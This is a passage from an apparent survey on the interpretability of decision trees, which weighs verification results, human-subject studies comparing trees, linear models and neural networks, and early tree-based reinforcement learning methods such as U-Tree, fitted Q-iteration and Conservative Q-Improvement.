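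Their other proofs are more limited. For CartPole, they used Z3 to prove that a tree with one test keeps the pole above a certain height. The proof took 1.5 seconds, but it covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step task and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its goal state from anywhere nearby. Neither their first tree nor the neural network it copied was stable, although the tree had a perfect score. So they trained another tree from a classical controller, with a linear function at each leaf instead of a fixed action. Sum-of-squares optimisation took 3.9 seconds to prove stability for all states within 0.03 of the goal on every feature, using a polynomial approximation of the physics. This is weak evidence for trees in particular, because the proof is about the linear function in the leaf that contains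 the goal, and the rest of the tree only determines where that leaf ends.

Only the robustness experiment compares a tree directly with a neural network. For the Atari version of Pong, computing the robustness of a 769-node tree took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. Bastani and colleagues did the same for a neural network using Reluplex, a tool for verifying such networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states, and they stopped the fifth run after an hour. The four completed runs took between 4 and about 220 times as long as those for the tree.

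### Were the tools alike?

Kohler and colleagues object that the programs for verifying trees and networks are very different, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from the times. The objection is fair, and the two tests differed in other ways. Bastani and colleagues verified a network that they had trained separately on the same features as the tree, rather than the network that the tree had copied, which took images as input. They also measured the tree's robustness to within 0.00001 but the network's only to within 0.1, which favours the network. Five states are also too few to estimate a typical ratio.

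A comparison that used the same method on both sides gives better evidence. An older training algorithm needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to match the perfect score of the 769-node tree. Computing robustness for the larger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state, about 13 times as long as for the smaller one. This was also slower than the network's fastest run, so a large enough tree can lose its speed advantage over the network.

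The complexity results do not depend on any particular software. Checking whether certain features guarantee a decision takes polynomial time for trees and is coNP-complete for MLPs. This supports the claim that trees are easier to verify in the worst case, but it does not predict how long verifying a given network will take. Kohler and colleagues credit Barceló and colleagues with the claim that verification time grows exponentially with the number of parameters, but the completeness results show only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if P ≠ NP. They do not establish how fast verification time grows in practice. Kohler and colleagues timed verification only for MLPs, so their timings cannot show whether trees are faster.

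### Easy to verify, hard to read

Kohler and colleagues also write that Bastani and colleagues consider trees more interpretable because they are faster to verify. But Bastani and colleagues treat verification and interpretability as separate goals. They say their aim is verification, and they describe earlier work on extracting trees as focused on interpretability.

Whether a computer can analyse a tree is a separate question from whether a person can understand it. The 769-node tree has 385 leaves, or 1,153 items by the count used earlier, which is more than the thousand parameters that Lipton thought nobody could contemplate at once. A computer can still analyse the tree around a given state in three seconds because it checks the leaves one at a time. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise calls VIPER's trees explainable but says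 that deep ones are not simulatable.

A model that is easy to read can still need verification. The 31-node tree for the simplified Pong has 16 leaves, which is within Vos and Verwer's limit. Somebody could follow every decision it makes and miss the flaw, because the failure depends on how the paddle and ball move over many steps.

After Z3 produced a losing game, Bastani and colleagues examined it by hand and found a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a test at the top of the tree that sends those states to a safer action, and left the rest of the tree unchanged. A designer could put the same kind of rule in front of a neural network. The original network did not have this flaw, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others.

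## What experiments with people show about trees and linear models

Measuring how well people understand a model requires experiments in which they work with trees, linear models or networks and researchers check their answers. Kohler and colleagues treat the matter as settled, writing that user studies "have established the common beliefs" that trees are more interpretable than linear models, oblique trees and MLPs.

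### The studies cited for the ranking

Kohler and colleagues cite four works for this claim: Freitas (2014), Freitas and colleagues (2010), Martens and colleagues (2011), and Verbeke and colleagues (2011). They also cite a 1999 article by Lavrač as evidence that people find models of the same class more or less interpretable depending on how many parameters the models have.

Freitas's 2014 paper, which Ringer and Tokic cite for much the same purpose, is a position paper, not a user study. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, describe it as a discussion, based on expert judgement, of the advantages and drawbacks of five ways of representing a classifier. They cite Freitas among those who consider trees and rules the most comprehensible classifiers. But they also cite him on the drawbacks of using a model's size to measure its comprehensibility,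 and his paper prompted them to investigate how far down a tree a reader has to look to answer a question.

The other works are probably not user studies of this kind either, though the evidence is indirect. Piltaver and colleagues contrast their own survey with papers that only measure a model's complexity, and they put Martens and colleagues in that group. The grouping isn't fully reliable, because it also includes Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), who did ask people for their opinions. Piltaver and colleagues also call the 2011 study "probably the first empirical study of classification-model comprehensibility". If they are right, neither the 2010 paper nor the 1999 article contains such an experiment.

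The word "probably" is needed here. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions two older studies of what users prefer. Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that users preferred trees to tables in games, and Hayete and Bienkowska (2004) found that they preferred ordinary splits to oblique ones. The second result would support part of the ranking, but Kohler and colleagues don't cite it. In their review of earlier experiments, Lage and colleagues don't mention Martens and colleagues or Verbeke and colleagues, though this omission proves little by itself.

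The citations matter because Kohler and colleagues validate their computer measurements of interpretability partly on the grounds that the measurements agree with "user studies". Agreement with a position paper is weaker support than agreement with a user study, because a position paper presents an expert's opinion.

### Trees, tables and rules

Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of classifiers produced by three tree-learning algorithms and three rule-learning algorithms. The students found the trees easier to understand than the rules. This result reflects only their impressions, and a student can find a diagram clear and still misread it.

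In later papers, Piltaver and colleagues report that the study found more complex classifiers less understandable, whereas Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Both can be true if larger models are usually, but not always, harder to understand.

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues gave credit-scoring models to business students who had no experience with decision tables, trees or rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the students had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured the students' accuracy, speed and confidence. Decision tables outperformed both trees and rules.

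The tables that did best were "single-hit" tables, in which every case matches exactly one entry. The clinic's first tree would become a table with three entries:

| Degrees above normal | Days ill | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | Any | Wait |
| More than 1 | At most 2 | Wait |
| More than 1 | More than 2 | Order the blood test |

Each table entry corresponds to one leaf, so the table and the tree express the same rule in different layouts. If students do better with the table, the layout must be the reason. Anyone who claims that trees are the most interpretable class therefore has to specify how the tree is shown to the reader, and even then this experiment contradicts the claim for novices.

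Huysmans and colleagues compared trees with rules, including oblique rules, which involve arithmetic because they test weighted sums of the inputs. But neither study included a linear model or a neural network, so neither can support ranking trees above either one.

### Trees, logistic regression and small networks

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) made that comparison directly in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people with at least a high school education through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly.

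Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. The researchers trained the models on four invented datasets with two, three or five inputs, labelled only with letters so that nobody could use prior knowledge. All the models were 100% accurate on test data, so differences in accuracy could not distort the comparison.

Participants saw a diagram of the tree. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. For the neural network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer. Slack and colleagues write that the network had one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet they print has two such layers.

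The first task was to work out the model's yes-or-no output for one input, which tests Lipton's simulatability for a single prediction. The second was to give the output after one of the numbers changed. The researchers balanced the questions so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
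| Output after one change | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with trees on both tasks. The difference between logistic regression and the network was statistically significant only for the changed input, where people using the network did no better than chance.

Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are "locally interpretable", because participants beat chance on both tasks. That is a low bar, since a group can beat chance even if most of its members are guessing. If everyone who could not work out an answer guessed, and half of those guesses were right, then a share p of correct answers would mean that only a share 2p − 1 of the participants had worked it out. For the original input, this gives 54% for the tree, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network.

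The worksheets made the logistic regression harder than it had to be. After adding up the total, participants had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. They could have skipped this step and checked whether the total was at least zero, which always gives the same answer. The second task was also uneven. With the tree, participants could trace a new path through the same diagram, but with the other two models they saw their earlier calculations and had no blanks for new ones, so an earlier arithmetic mistake could mislead them again.

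The choice of data probably worked against the trees. Slack and colleagues rotated three of the four datasets, which would produce slanted boundaries that ordinary trees fit poorly. They also didn't limit the trees' depth. The tree they print takes five tests for one input and ten for another. Any tree with a path of ten tests has at least 11 leaves, or 31 items by the count used earlier, while a logistic regression with two features has three parameters. People were still better at following the much larger tree, presumably because they only had to read one path and didn't have to multiply.

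This result favours trees on the second of Lipton's two subtypes of simulatability, the work needed to make one prediction. It does not test the first subtype, because no participant had to understand a whole tree.

Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations a computer performs to run a model could measure how hard the model is for people to follow. People took longer on models with more operations, and some took over 30 minutes on a network. But trees were the only model for which accuracy clearly fell as operations increased. Logistic regression and networks showed no clear trend, and their operation counts did not overlap, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of the kind of model. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which had more than 100 operations. Since nobody saw a tree or logistic regression with that many, the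 number of operations alone could explain the failure.

### What makes a tree or a rule harder to use

Piltaver and colleagues studied only decision trees and varied their structure. They put 98 questions to 69 people, including data-mining experts and novices. Everybody answered every question, so the researchers could compare each person's performance on different trees. In one task, respondents saw a table of attributes and used a tree to classify the case. In others, they rated trees or said which of two was more comprehensible. The trees dealt with a subject familiar to the respondents, whereas Slack and colleagues used lettered inputs.

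In the tasks where Piltaver and colleagues measured performance, the trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and each test in a tree had two to four branches. They recorded how long people took, whether they answered correctly and how difficult they found the question. The most important influence was what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf someone has to reach to answer the question. It ranged from one to seven in their survey.

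Question depth depends on both the task and the tree. In the clinic's first tree, a question about a patient with a normal temperature has a depth of one, because answering it takes only the first split. A question about whether the clinic ever orders a test for somebody with a fever has a depth of two. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most questions end near the root, and counting its leaves does not show this.

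Piltaver and colleagues propose two better measures, one of which is a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves. If each weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, the sum is the average number of tests per case. In the clinic, if 80% of patients have a temperature at most one degree above normal, it is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

If only 20% do, the same tree scores 1.8. The second measure is a weighted sum of the number of branches along each path, which counts the alternatives a reader has to consider on the way down. The survey results supported both measures, at least for trees of this size. But the largest tree had fewer leaves than Vos and Verwer allow, so we can't determine from the survey at what size readers start to fail.

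Lage and colleagues studied rules in more detail, using decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. To keep participants from relying on prior knowledge, they invented aliens whose diets or medical treatments depended on conditions such as the weather and the alien's mood. Participants had to choose a recommendation that fitted the rules, check one that somebody else had made, or say whether its correctness would change if one condition changed.

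Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and divided them among six experiments. They kept only the 367 who passed the practice questions and spent five minutes or less on every question. Their results therefore describe people who could already do the task reasonably well.

Each extra line in a rule set added only about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "rainy or grumpy", added about six seconds. Giving the combination a name and defining it separately, instead of spelling it out wherever it was needed, slowed people by 8 seconds in one setting and 13 in the other. Repeating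 a condition in several rules had no significant effect.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy first, so any extra difficulty made them slower instead. Questions about a changed condition produced more errors, unlike those in Slack and colleagues' study of trees. But participants in Lage and colleagues' study had to assess both the original case and the changed one, which is more work than finding a new output.

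A designer who limits only a model's length may therefore be limiting the wrong property. New concepts may also make neural networks harder to follow, since each hidden unit is a new quantity for the reader to keep track of. However, Lage and colleagues did not test networks, and the concepts in their study had meaningful names, which hidden units usually lack.

### Formulas

Most people can probably follow a short weighted sum more easily than a short formula full of square roots. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to measure such differences. They generated 1,000 random formulas from constants, up to four variables, and operations such as addition, powers and cosines. They then sent a survey to research groups and academic departments and shared it on social media.

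Each of the 334 responses covered eight multiple-choice questions, giving 2,672 answers. Half the questions tested simulatability by asking for a formula's approximate value or its graph. The other half tested decomposability by asking how the formula behaved as one variable changed, for instance whether it was always defined. This is a narrow version of Lipton's idea of decomposability, because a variable called x₂ has no meaning outside the formula.

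Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, which gave a score φ between 0 and 100%. They then fitted a linear model to predict that score:

φ = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5c.

Here ℓ is the number of variables, constants and operations, n is the number of operations, m is the number of operations other than ordinary arithmetic, and c is the number of times one such operation is applied directly to the result of another.

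By this formula, the clinic's linear model 2x₁ + x₂ − 5 has ℓ = 7 and n = 3, so it scores about 76. A weighted sum of five inputs plus a constant has ℓ = 21 and n = 10 and scores about 70. The formula sin(cos(x)) has only three symbols but scores about 66, because it contains two non-arithmetic operations, one inside the other. For formulas, the kind of operation matters much more than length.

These predictions are rough. The model accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores on held-out data, with an average error of 26%, and Virgolin and colleagues fitted it to only 73 groups of answers. The model also assumes that each extra symbol lowers the predicted score by the same amount, however long the formula already is, but a person might manage a weighted sum of five inputs and give up at fifty. The survey included no trees, so it doesn't show whether a weighted sum is easier than a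 sequence of threshold tests.

### Predicting the output of a linear model

Somebody who can predict a model's output doesn't necessarily make better use of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight features and, almost always, the same rounded predictions. The experiments varied whether the model used two of those features or all eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients.

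The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The two-feature model therefore predicts a price of $1,015,000 for a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom. The eight-feature model used the same two coefficients and added six others, including one for the distance to the subway.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people began with ten practice apartments, for which they also saw the actual price. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

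People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worst, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The eight-feature model has nine parameters, fewer than half of the 20 that Lipton thought most people could handle. Anyone with a calculator could have computed its prediction exactly, but many participants evidently did not. Simulatability concerns whether a person can do the calculation, while this experiment measured whether people did it when nobody made them, which is closer to how a busy user would treat a model.

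The model's coefficients may also have confused people. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because that number is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the negative weight may have looked like a mistake. The clinic's −3 for an oral thermometer presents the same difficulty.

Being better at predicting the model did not change how closely people followed it. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients gave final estimates no closer to their model's predictions than participants with the hidden eight-feature model did. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, since it was more accurate on average than they were. Participants with any of the models did better than those without one.

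The third experiment looked at this more directly. About 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew that there would be a model, and could revise their estimates afterwards. The researchers calculated the weight each person gave to the model's advice as

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.25. Again, the weights did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

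### Noticing when the model is wrong

People often want a transparent model so that its users can catch its mistakes. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model values it at $1,516,000, of which the two extra bathrooms account for $700,000. The apartment has no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one.

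In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated prediction, so they corrected the mistake less than people who could not. For a second apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients did not significantly affect how far people departed from the model's prediction, but their estimates of the actual price were worse.

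The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people had already committed to an estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes of the disadvantage. Working out the model's prediction first might have fixed a high number in people's minds, and the coefficients might have distracted them from the odd combination of rooms.

They tested the second explanation in a fourth experiment with 800 people, which used only the two-feature model and did not ask people to guess its output. Half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the coefficients did worse than those who didn't when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant among participants who got the warning.

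The researchers attribute the effect to information overload. That fits the results, but "overload" seems a strong word for two coefficients and a constant, which is about as small as a useful linear model gets. A simpler explanation is that people who see a calculation check it and pay less attention to whether it makes sense for the case in front of them. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, but under either one, making the model smaller would not obviously help.

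Reading the coefficients did help the researchers. They could see that the model would add $350,000 for every bathroom whatever the number of bedrooms, and they used this to invent apartments it would overprice. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. So transparency harmed laypeople who had to judge one apartment at a time, but it helped specialists who were looking for failures before anyone used the model. The pneumonia researchers who spotted the asthma rule were specialists of this kind.

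### How far the evidence reaches

Only Slack and colleagues compared people's performance on trees, a linear model and neural networks in one experiment. Their results match the customary ranking, but they show only that laypeople trace a path through a diagram more reliably than they complete a worksheet of multiplications. Huysmans and colleagues' students did better with tables than with trees. A better worksheet, or a calculator that did the sums, might also narrow the gap between linear models and trees.

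Most participants were students or paid online workers, though one survey included data-mining experts and another included some academics. Nobody tested doctors on a medical model or engineers on a controller. The experiments by Slack and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues deliberately removed prior knowledge. This made them a fair test of following instructions but left out much of what Lipton meant by decomposability. Their participants could not have noticed a weight with the wrong sign, because neither sign would look wrong for an input called "a".

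The models were also small wherever people had to understand more than one prediction. The trees in Piltaver and colleagues' performance tasks had at most 11 leaves. None of these experiments shows whether a person can understand a tree with 16 or 64 leaves, and none involved a policy, where one decision leads to the next. The experiments give some support for choosing a tree over a linear model or a network when someone needs to trace individual decisions. They don't show that a tree helps its users catch mistakes. Only one experiment tested whether seeing inside a model helps with this, and it used linear models. Seeing inside them either made no difference or made people worse at catching mistakes.

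## Early uses of trees in reinforcement learning

The researchers who first used trees in reinforcement learning mostly wanted to help the learning program cope with large numbers of states, and making policies readable became a stated aim only later. Many learning algorithms estimate an action value Q(s, a), the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, the best known of them, updates its estimate after every step:

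Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In its simplest form, the algorithm keeps a table with an entry for each pair of state and action. Twenty yes-or-no inputs give 1,048,576 states, and the agent learns nothing about a state until it visits that state. A tree can put states that differ only in irrelevant ways into the same leaf, so experience in one of them updates the estimates for all of them.

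### Growing a tree from one leaf

Suppose a robot can work or recharge, and observes whether its battery is low and whether the corridor light is on. The tree starts as a single leaf, which treats all states alike. Each time the robot works, the program records its observations and the estimated return, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). After ten records, the returns are 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 with a charged battery and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 with a low one.

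The averages are 8.6 and 3.6, but the difference could be luck, so the program applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of each sample at or below each value and takes the largest gap. Here the largest gap is 0.8, because four of the five low-battery returns are at or below 4 and none of the others are. If the battery made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 8% of the time with five records on each side, but only 0.2% of the time with ten. The program therefore waits for more data. If the gap persists, it splits the leaf on the battery and repeats the process in both new leaves. The tree tests the light only if the light also produces such a gap.

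Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, grew trees in this way with their G algorithm, which works on yes-or-no inputs. In one domain G reliably found the optimal policy, but a neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard method, never did, even though they tried many settings. They also found that backpropagation may have succeeded on an earlier task because the task was linear, which suggests that a linear model might have done just as well there.

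Like CART, G considers one input at a time, so it would have no basis for splitting if the reward depended on a combination of inputs like the two stairwell switches.

*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) describes U-Tree, which can find such combinations. U-Tree grows provisional branches below each leaf, sorts past experiences into them, and makes a branch permanent if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows a difference in returns. When the provisional branches are two levels deep, U-Tree can detect that two inputs matter together. A node can also test what the agent saw or did some steps earlier, which gives the agent a short-term memory.

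McCallum needed this memory for a simulated highway on which the agent steers between faster and slower trucks but can look in only one direction at a time. The agent loses 10 points for scraping a truck and 1 point whenever a fast truck behind it honks, and gains 0.1 for clear progress. The sensors have over 2,500 possible readings. The agent sometimes needs to remember three readings, and one that always remembered three would have to distinguish 2,500³, or more than 15 billion, combinations. U-Tree needed 143 leaves, and its policy did better than one an expert wrote by hand in two hours.

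McCallum's stated aims were to ignore irrelevant inputs and to recover information that the agent could not currently see. He calls the 143 states "more manageable" than the billions, but he is comparing how much the agent has to learn. A person reading the policy would face about nine times as many leaves as Vos and Verwer allow.

Uther and Veloso (1998) extended U-Tree to continuous inputs in *Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning*. They too were concerned with efficiency, which they say can fall exponentially as the state space grows.

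Pyeatt and Howe (2001) also grew a tree to hold action values, in "Decision Tree Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning". *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that Pyeatt published in 2003. Each leaf keeps a history of the changes in its action values, and the program splits the leaf when the history seems to come from two distributions. In the robot's first leaf, for example, the value of working would settle near 6. Experiences with a charged battery would keep raising it and experiences with a low battery would keep lowering it, so the changes would form two clusters.

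### Trees computed from a known model

If the transition function and rewards are known, a computer can calculate an optimal policy without trial and error, but the standard methods go through the states one by one. *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 1995) proposed structured policy iteration to avoid listing the states. Policy iteration alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and changing the policy wherever another action would be better. The structured version does both steps on trees.

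Suppose a mail robot has ten yes-or-no features, which makes 1,024 states. It earns 1 point at every step on which its parcel has already been delivered. The action "deliver" succeeds with probability 0.8 if the robot is carrying the parcel. With one step left, the value depends on a single feature, and is 1 if the parcel has been delivered and 0 otherwise. With two steps left and γ = 0.9, the value of choosing "deliver" is

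- 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 if the parcel has already been delivered,
- 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if it has not and the robot is carrying it,
- 0 otherwise.

To get from the first tree to the second, the computer only has to look up which features affect delivery. The second tree has three leaves and does not use the other eight features. Going back another step adds whatever determines whether the robot is carrying the parcel.

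These trees can also become large, because each step may separate states whose values differ only slightly. In *Approximating Value Trees in Structured Dynamic Programming*, Boutilier and Dearden therefore prune the trees and let a leaf stand for a range of values. For example, two leaves with values of 0.70 and 0.72 might become one leaf for 0.70 to 0.72. Their reason for wanting small trees was to keep the computation within acceptable limits. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt give a similar reason in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (2000), where they aim to reduce the combinatorial problems of methods that work state by state.

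*Iterative Bounding MDPs* lists other early papers that used trees to represent the transition model or the reward function, rather than a policy or its values.

### Fitted Q-iteration and ensembles

In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) used trees to learn from a fixed batch of recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Their method, fitted Q-iteration, turns reinforcement learning into a series of ordinary prediction problems. It first trains a model to predict the reward from the state and action. It then repeatedly trains a new model to predict r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where Q is the previous model and γ discounts future rewards. The second model estimates the value of acting for two steps, the third for three, and so on.

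Any method for predicting numbers can do the training, but with some methods the estimates grow without limit. This can't happen with trees, because each leaf predicts the average of the training values in it. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ is 0.95, no estimate can exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Ernst and colleagues also mention that trees are fast to compute, handle many inputs, need little manual adjustment, and are robust to noise and irrelevant variables, but they do not list readability as an advantage.

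They compared five tree methods on control problems ranging from a one-dimensional task to balancing and riding a bicycle. Two of the methods build a single tree, and the other three average the predictions of an ensemble of trees, usually 50. The ensembles performed well, and the most accurate results came from "extremely randomized trees", which choose the best of a few random candidates for each test.

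An ensemble loses most of what makes a single tree easy to follow. With 50 trees, eight tests on each path and four actions, working out one decision by hand takes 50 × 8 × 4 = 1,600 comparisons and then four averages. Reading the trees separately does not help much either, because the policy depends on their average. If the state is a single number and each tree has 16 leaves, which is within Vos and Verwer's limit, then each tree has 15 thresholds. The average can therefore change at up to 750 places, and a single tree that computed the same function could need 751 leaves.

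The training can be easier to understand than the resulting tree. Ernst and colleagues guarantee that fitted Q-iteration converges for two of their five methods, because those methods can keep the same tests from one round to the next. Both choose their tests without looking at the values the tree must predict. One halves the data on each input in turn, and the other chooses tests at random and averages many trees. Choosing tests this way helps algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, but readers can't learn from the tests which features matter.

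### Storing values or storing actions

A tree that stores action values usually has to be larger than one that only stores actions, because states with the same best action can have different values. For example, suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor of eight cells, and earns 1 point when it leaves through an exit at the right-hand end, which ends the task. The best action is always to move right, so a policy tree needs only one leaf. But with γ = 0.9, moving right is worth 1 in the last cell, 0.9 in the cell before it, 0.81 in the one before that, and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 in the first. A tree that stores these values exactly needs eight leaves, and in a corridor of 1,000 cells it would need 1,000.

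The agent does not need exact values to act well. Suppose a value tree has only one leaf, and the agent tries each action equally often in every cell. Moving right leads out of the corridor one time in eight and otherwise back to the same leaf, so its value q satisfies

q = 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 0.9q,

which gives q ≈ 0.588. Moving left always leads back to the same leaf, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.588 ≈ 0.529. The agent correctly prefers to move right. But a program that splits on differences in return will notice that moving right yields 1 in the last cell and only 0.529 elsewhere, and will separate that cell from the rest. The cell next to it then stands out in the same way, and with enough data the program continues until every cell has its own leaf.

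After training, a designer could replace the values in each leaf with the best action and merge neighbouring leaves that agree, which would reduce this tree to one leaf again. On harder tasks, splits that matter only for the values may sit above splits that matter for the actions, and merging leaves will not remove them. However, the stored values show readers how close a decision was. In the one-leaf tree, the value of moving right is only 0.059 higher than the value of moving left, which a policy tree would not show.

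### Conservative Q-Improvement

Roth and colleagues designed Conservative Q-Improvement (CQI) to avoid such unnecessary splits, and their stated purpose is interpretability. They imagine a household robot whose owner goes on a diet and edits the relevant part of its policy instead of waiting for it to relearn. They write that none of the earlier tree methods they review limited the size of the tree or valued a smaller one for its own sake. They assume that smaller trees are easier to understand, and did not test this on people. They base this assumption partly on a report by Michie that chess experts had difficulty understanding a program that explained itself with a complex decision tree.

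Roth and colleagues still store action values in the leaves while the agent learns, but they use a different criterion for splitting. For every possible split of a leaf, the program estimates the action values that the two new leaves would have and how often the agent would visit each. It then calculates

gain = P × [v₁(max Q₁ − Q) + v₂(max Q₂ − Q)].

Here v₁ and v₂ are the visit frequencies of the two new leaves, max Q₁ and max Q₂ are the values of their best actions, and Q is a value in the current leaf. The factor P is the product of the visit frequencies on the path from the root, and it reduces the gain for leaves that the agent rarely reaches.

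In the corridor, separating the last cell gives a gain of 7/8 × (0.529 − 0.588) + 1/8 × (1 − 0.588) = 0, so there is no reason to split. A split does help when a leaf mixes two equally common kinds of state, one where left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, and another where these values are swapped. Both actions then average 0.5 across the leaf, and separating the two kinds raises the better action's value to 1 on each side, a gain of 0.5.

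The rule Roth and colleagues published is less strict than this, because Q is the value of the action the agent has just taken, which may have been chosen at random. If the agent in the corridor has just tried moving left, Q is 0.529 and the same useless split has a gain of 0.059.

The program splits the leaf only if the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts high, shrinks by 0.01% after every step without a split, and returns to its starting value after a split. The program therefore makes splits with large gains first, and has time to learn the new leaves' values before the next split.

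Roth and colleagues tested CQI on RobotNav, a simulated two-dimensional world in which a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with Pyeatt's method, the best earlier one they knew of. They searched for good settings for both methods, tuning CQI once for reward and once for small trees, and ran each version for ten trials of 500,000 training steps. The table gives the averages across trials, with the number of leaves calculated from the number of nodes.

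| Method | Nodes | Leaves | Reward per episode | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyeatt's method | 194.2 | 97.6 | −75.73 | 59.05 |
| CQI, tuned for reward | 20.2 | 10.6 | −18.59 | 0.45 |
| CQI, tuned for size | 7 | 4 | −27.20 | 26.50 |

One of the ten trials with the smallest trees failed, which made their average worse. The other nine averaged −18.8, almost the same as the trees with 20 nodes. By the count used earlier, a tree with four leaves has ten items to read, compared with about 290 for the average tree from Pyeatt's method.

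The exact size of seven nodes probably depends as much on the length of training as on the task. In these trials the threshold for splitting started at 10 million and took roughly 127,000 to 161,000 steps to fall low enough to allow a split with a gain between 1 and 30. That left time for three splits in 500,000 steps, and three splits make seven nodes. Roth and colleagues found that rewards collapsed when they raised the starting threshold above 100 million, and they explain that the program then cannot make enough splits before training ends.

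Roth and colleagues also forced Pyeatt's method to produce small trees by making each leaf collect at least 50,000 records before splitting. The trees shrank to 19 and 21 nodes, but the average reward fell to about −102.6. The change also delayed every split and left less time to learn afterwards, so this result is weaker evidence against value-based splitting than it seems. They mention similar results in preliminary experiments on other tasks, but give figures only for RobotNav.

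CQI only adds to the tree, so a poor early split stays in place, as in CART. Roth and colleagues suggest that future work could rebalance the tree during training. Other researchers have used gradients or search to optimise a policy tree's tests together.

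## Training a tree policy directly from reward

In the four-cell grid world, the best tree moves right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. Suppose a program adjusts the threshold v in the test x ≤ v. For an agent that starts in the top left cell, the policy is worth 98.01r at every threshold from 0.5 to just under 1.5. Below this range the tree always moves down, and above it the tree always moves right, so the agent never reaches the goal. Programs that train neural networks use gradients, which measure how much the result would change if each parameter changed slightly. The gradient for this threshold is zero almost everywhere, so the program cannot use it to decide which way to move v.

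A policy also determines its own training data. An agent that starts in the top left cell and always moves down never sees the right-hand column, so it collects no data about what to do there. In ordinary prediction, the training cases don't depend on the tree, but in reinforcement learning a new test at the root changes which states the agent reaches, and the tests below it may then be wrong for those states. Xiong and colleagues say this is why nobody can simply optimise a tree policy on a fixed set of examples.

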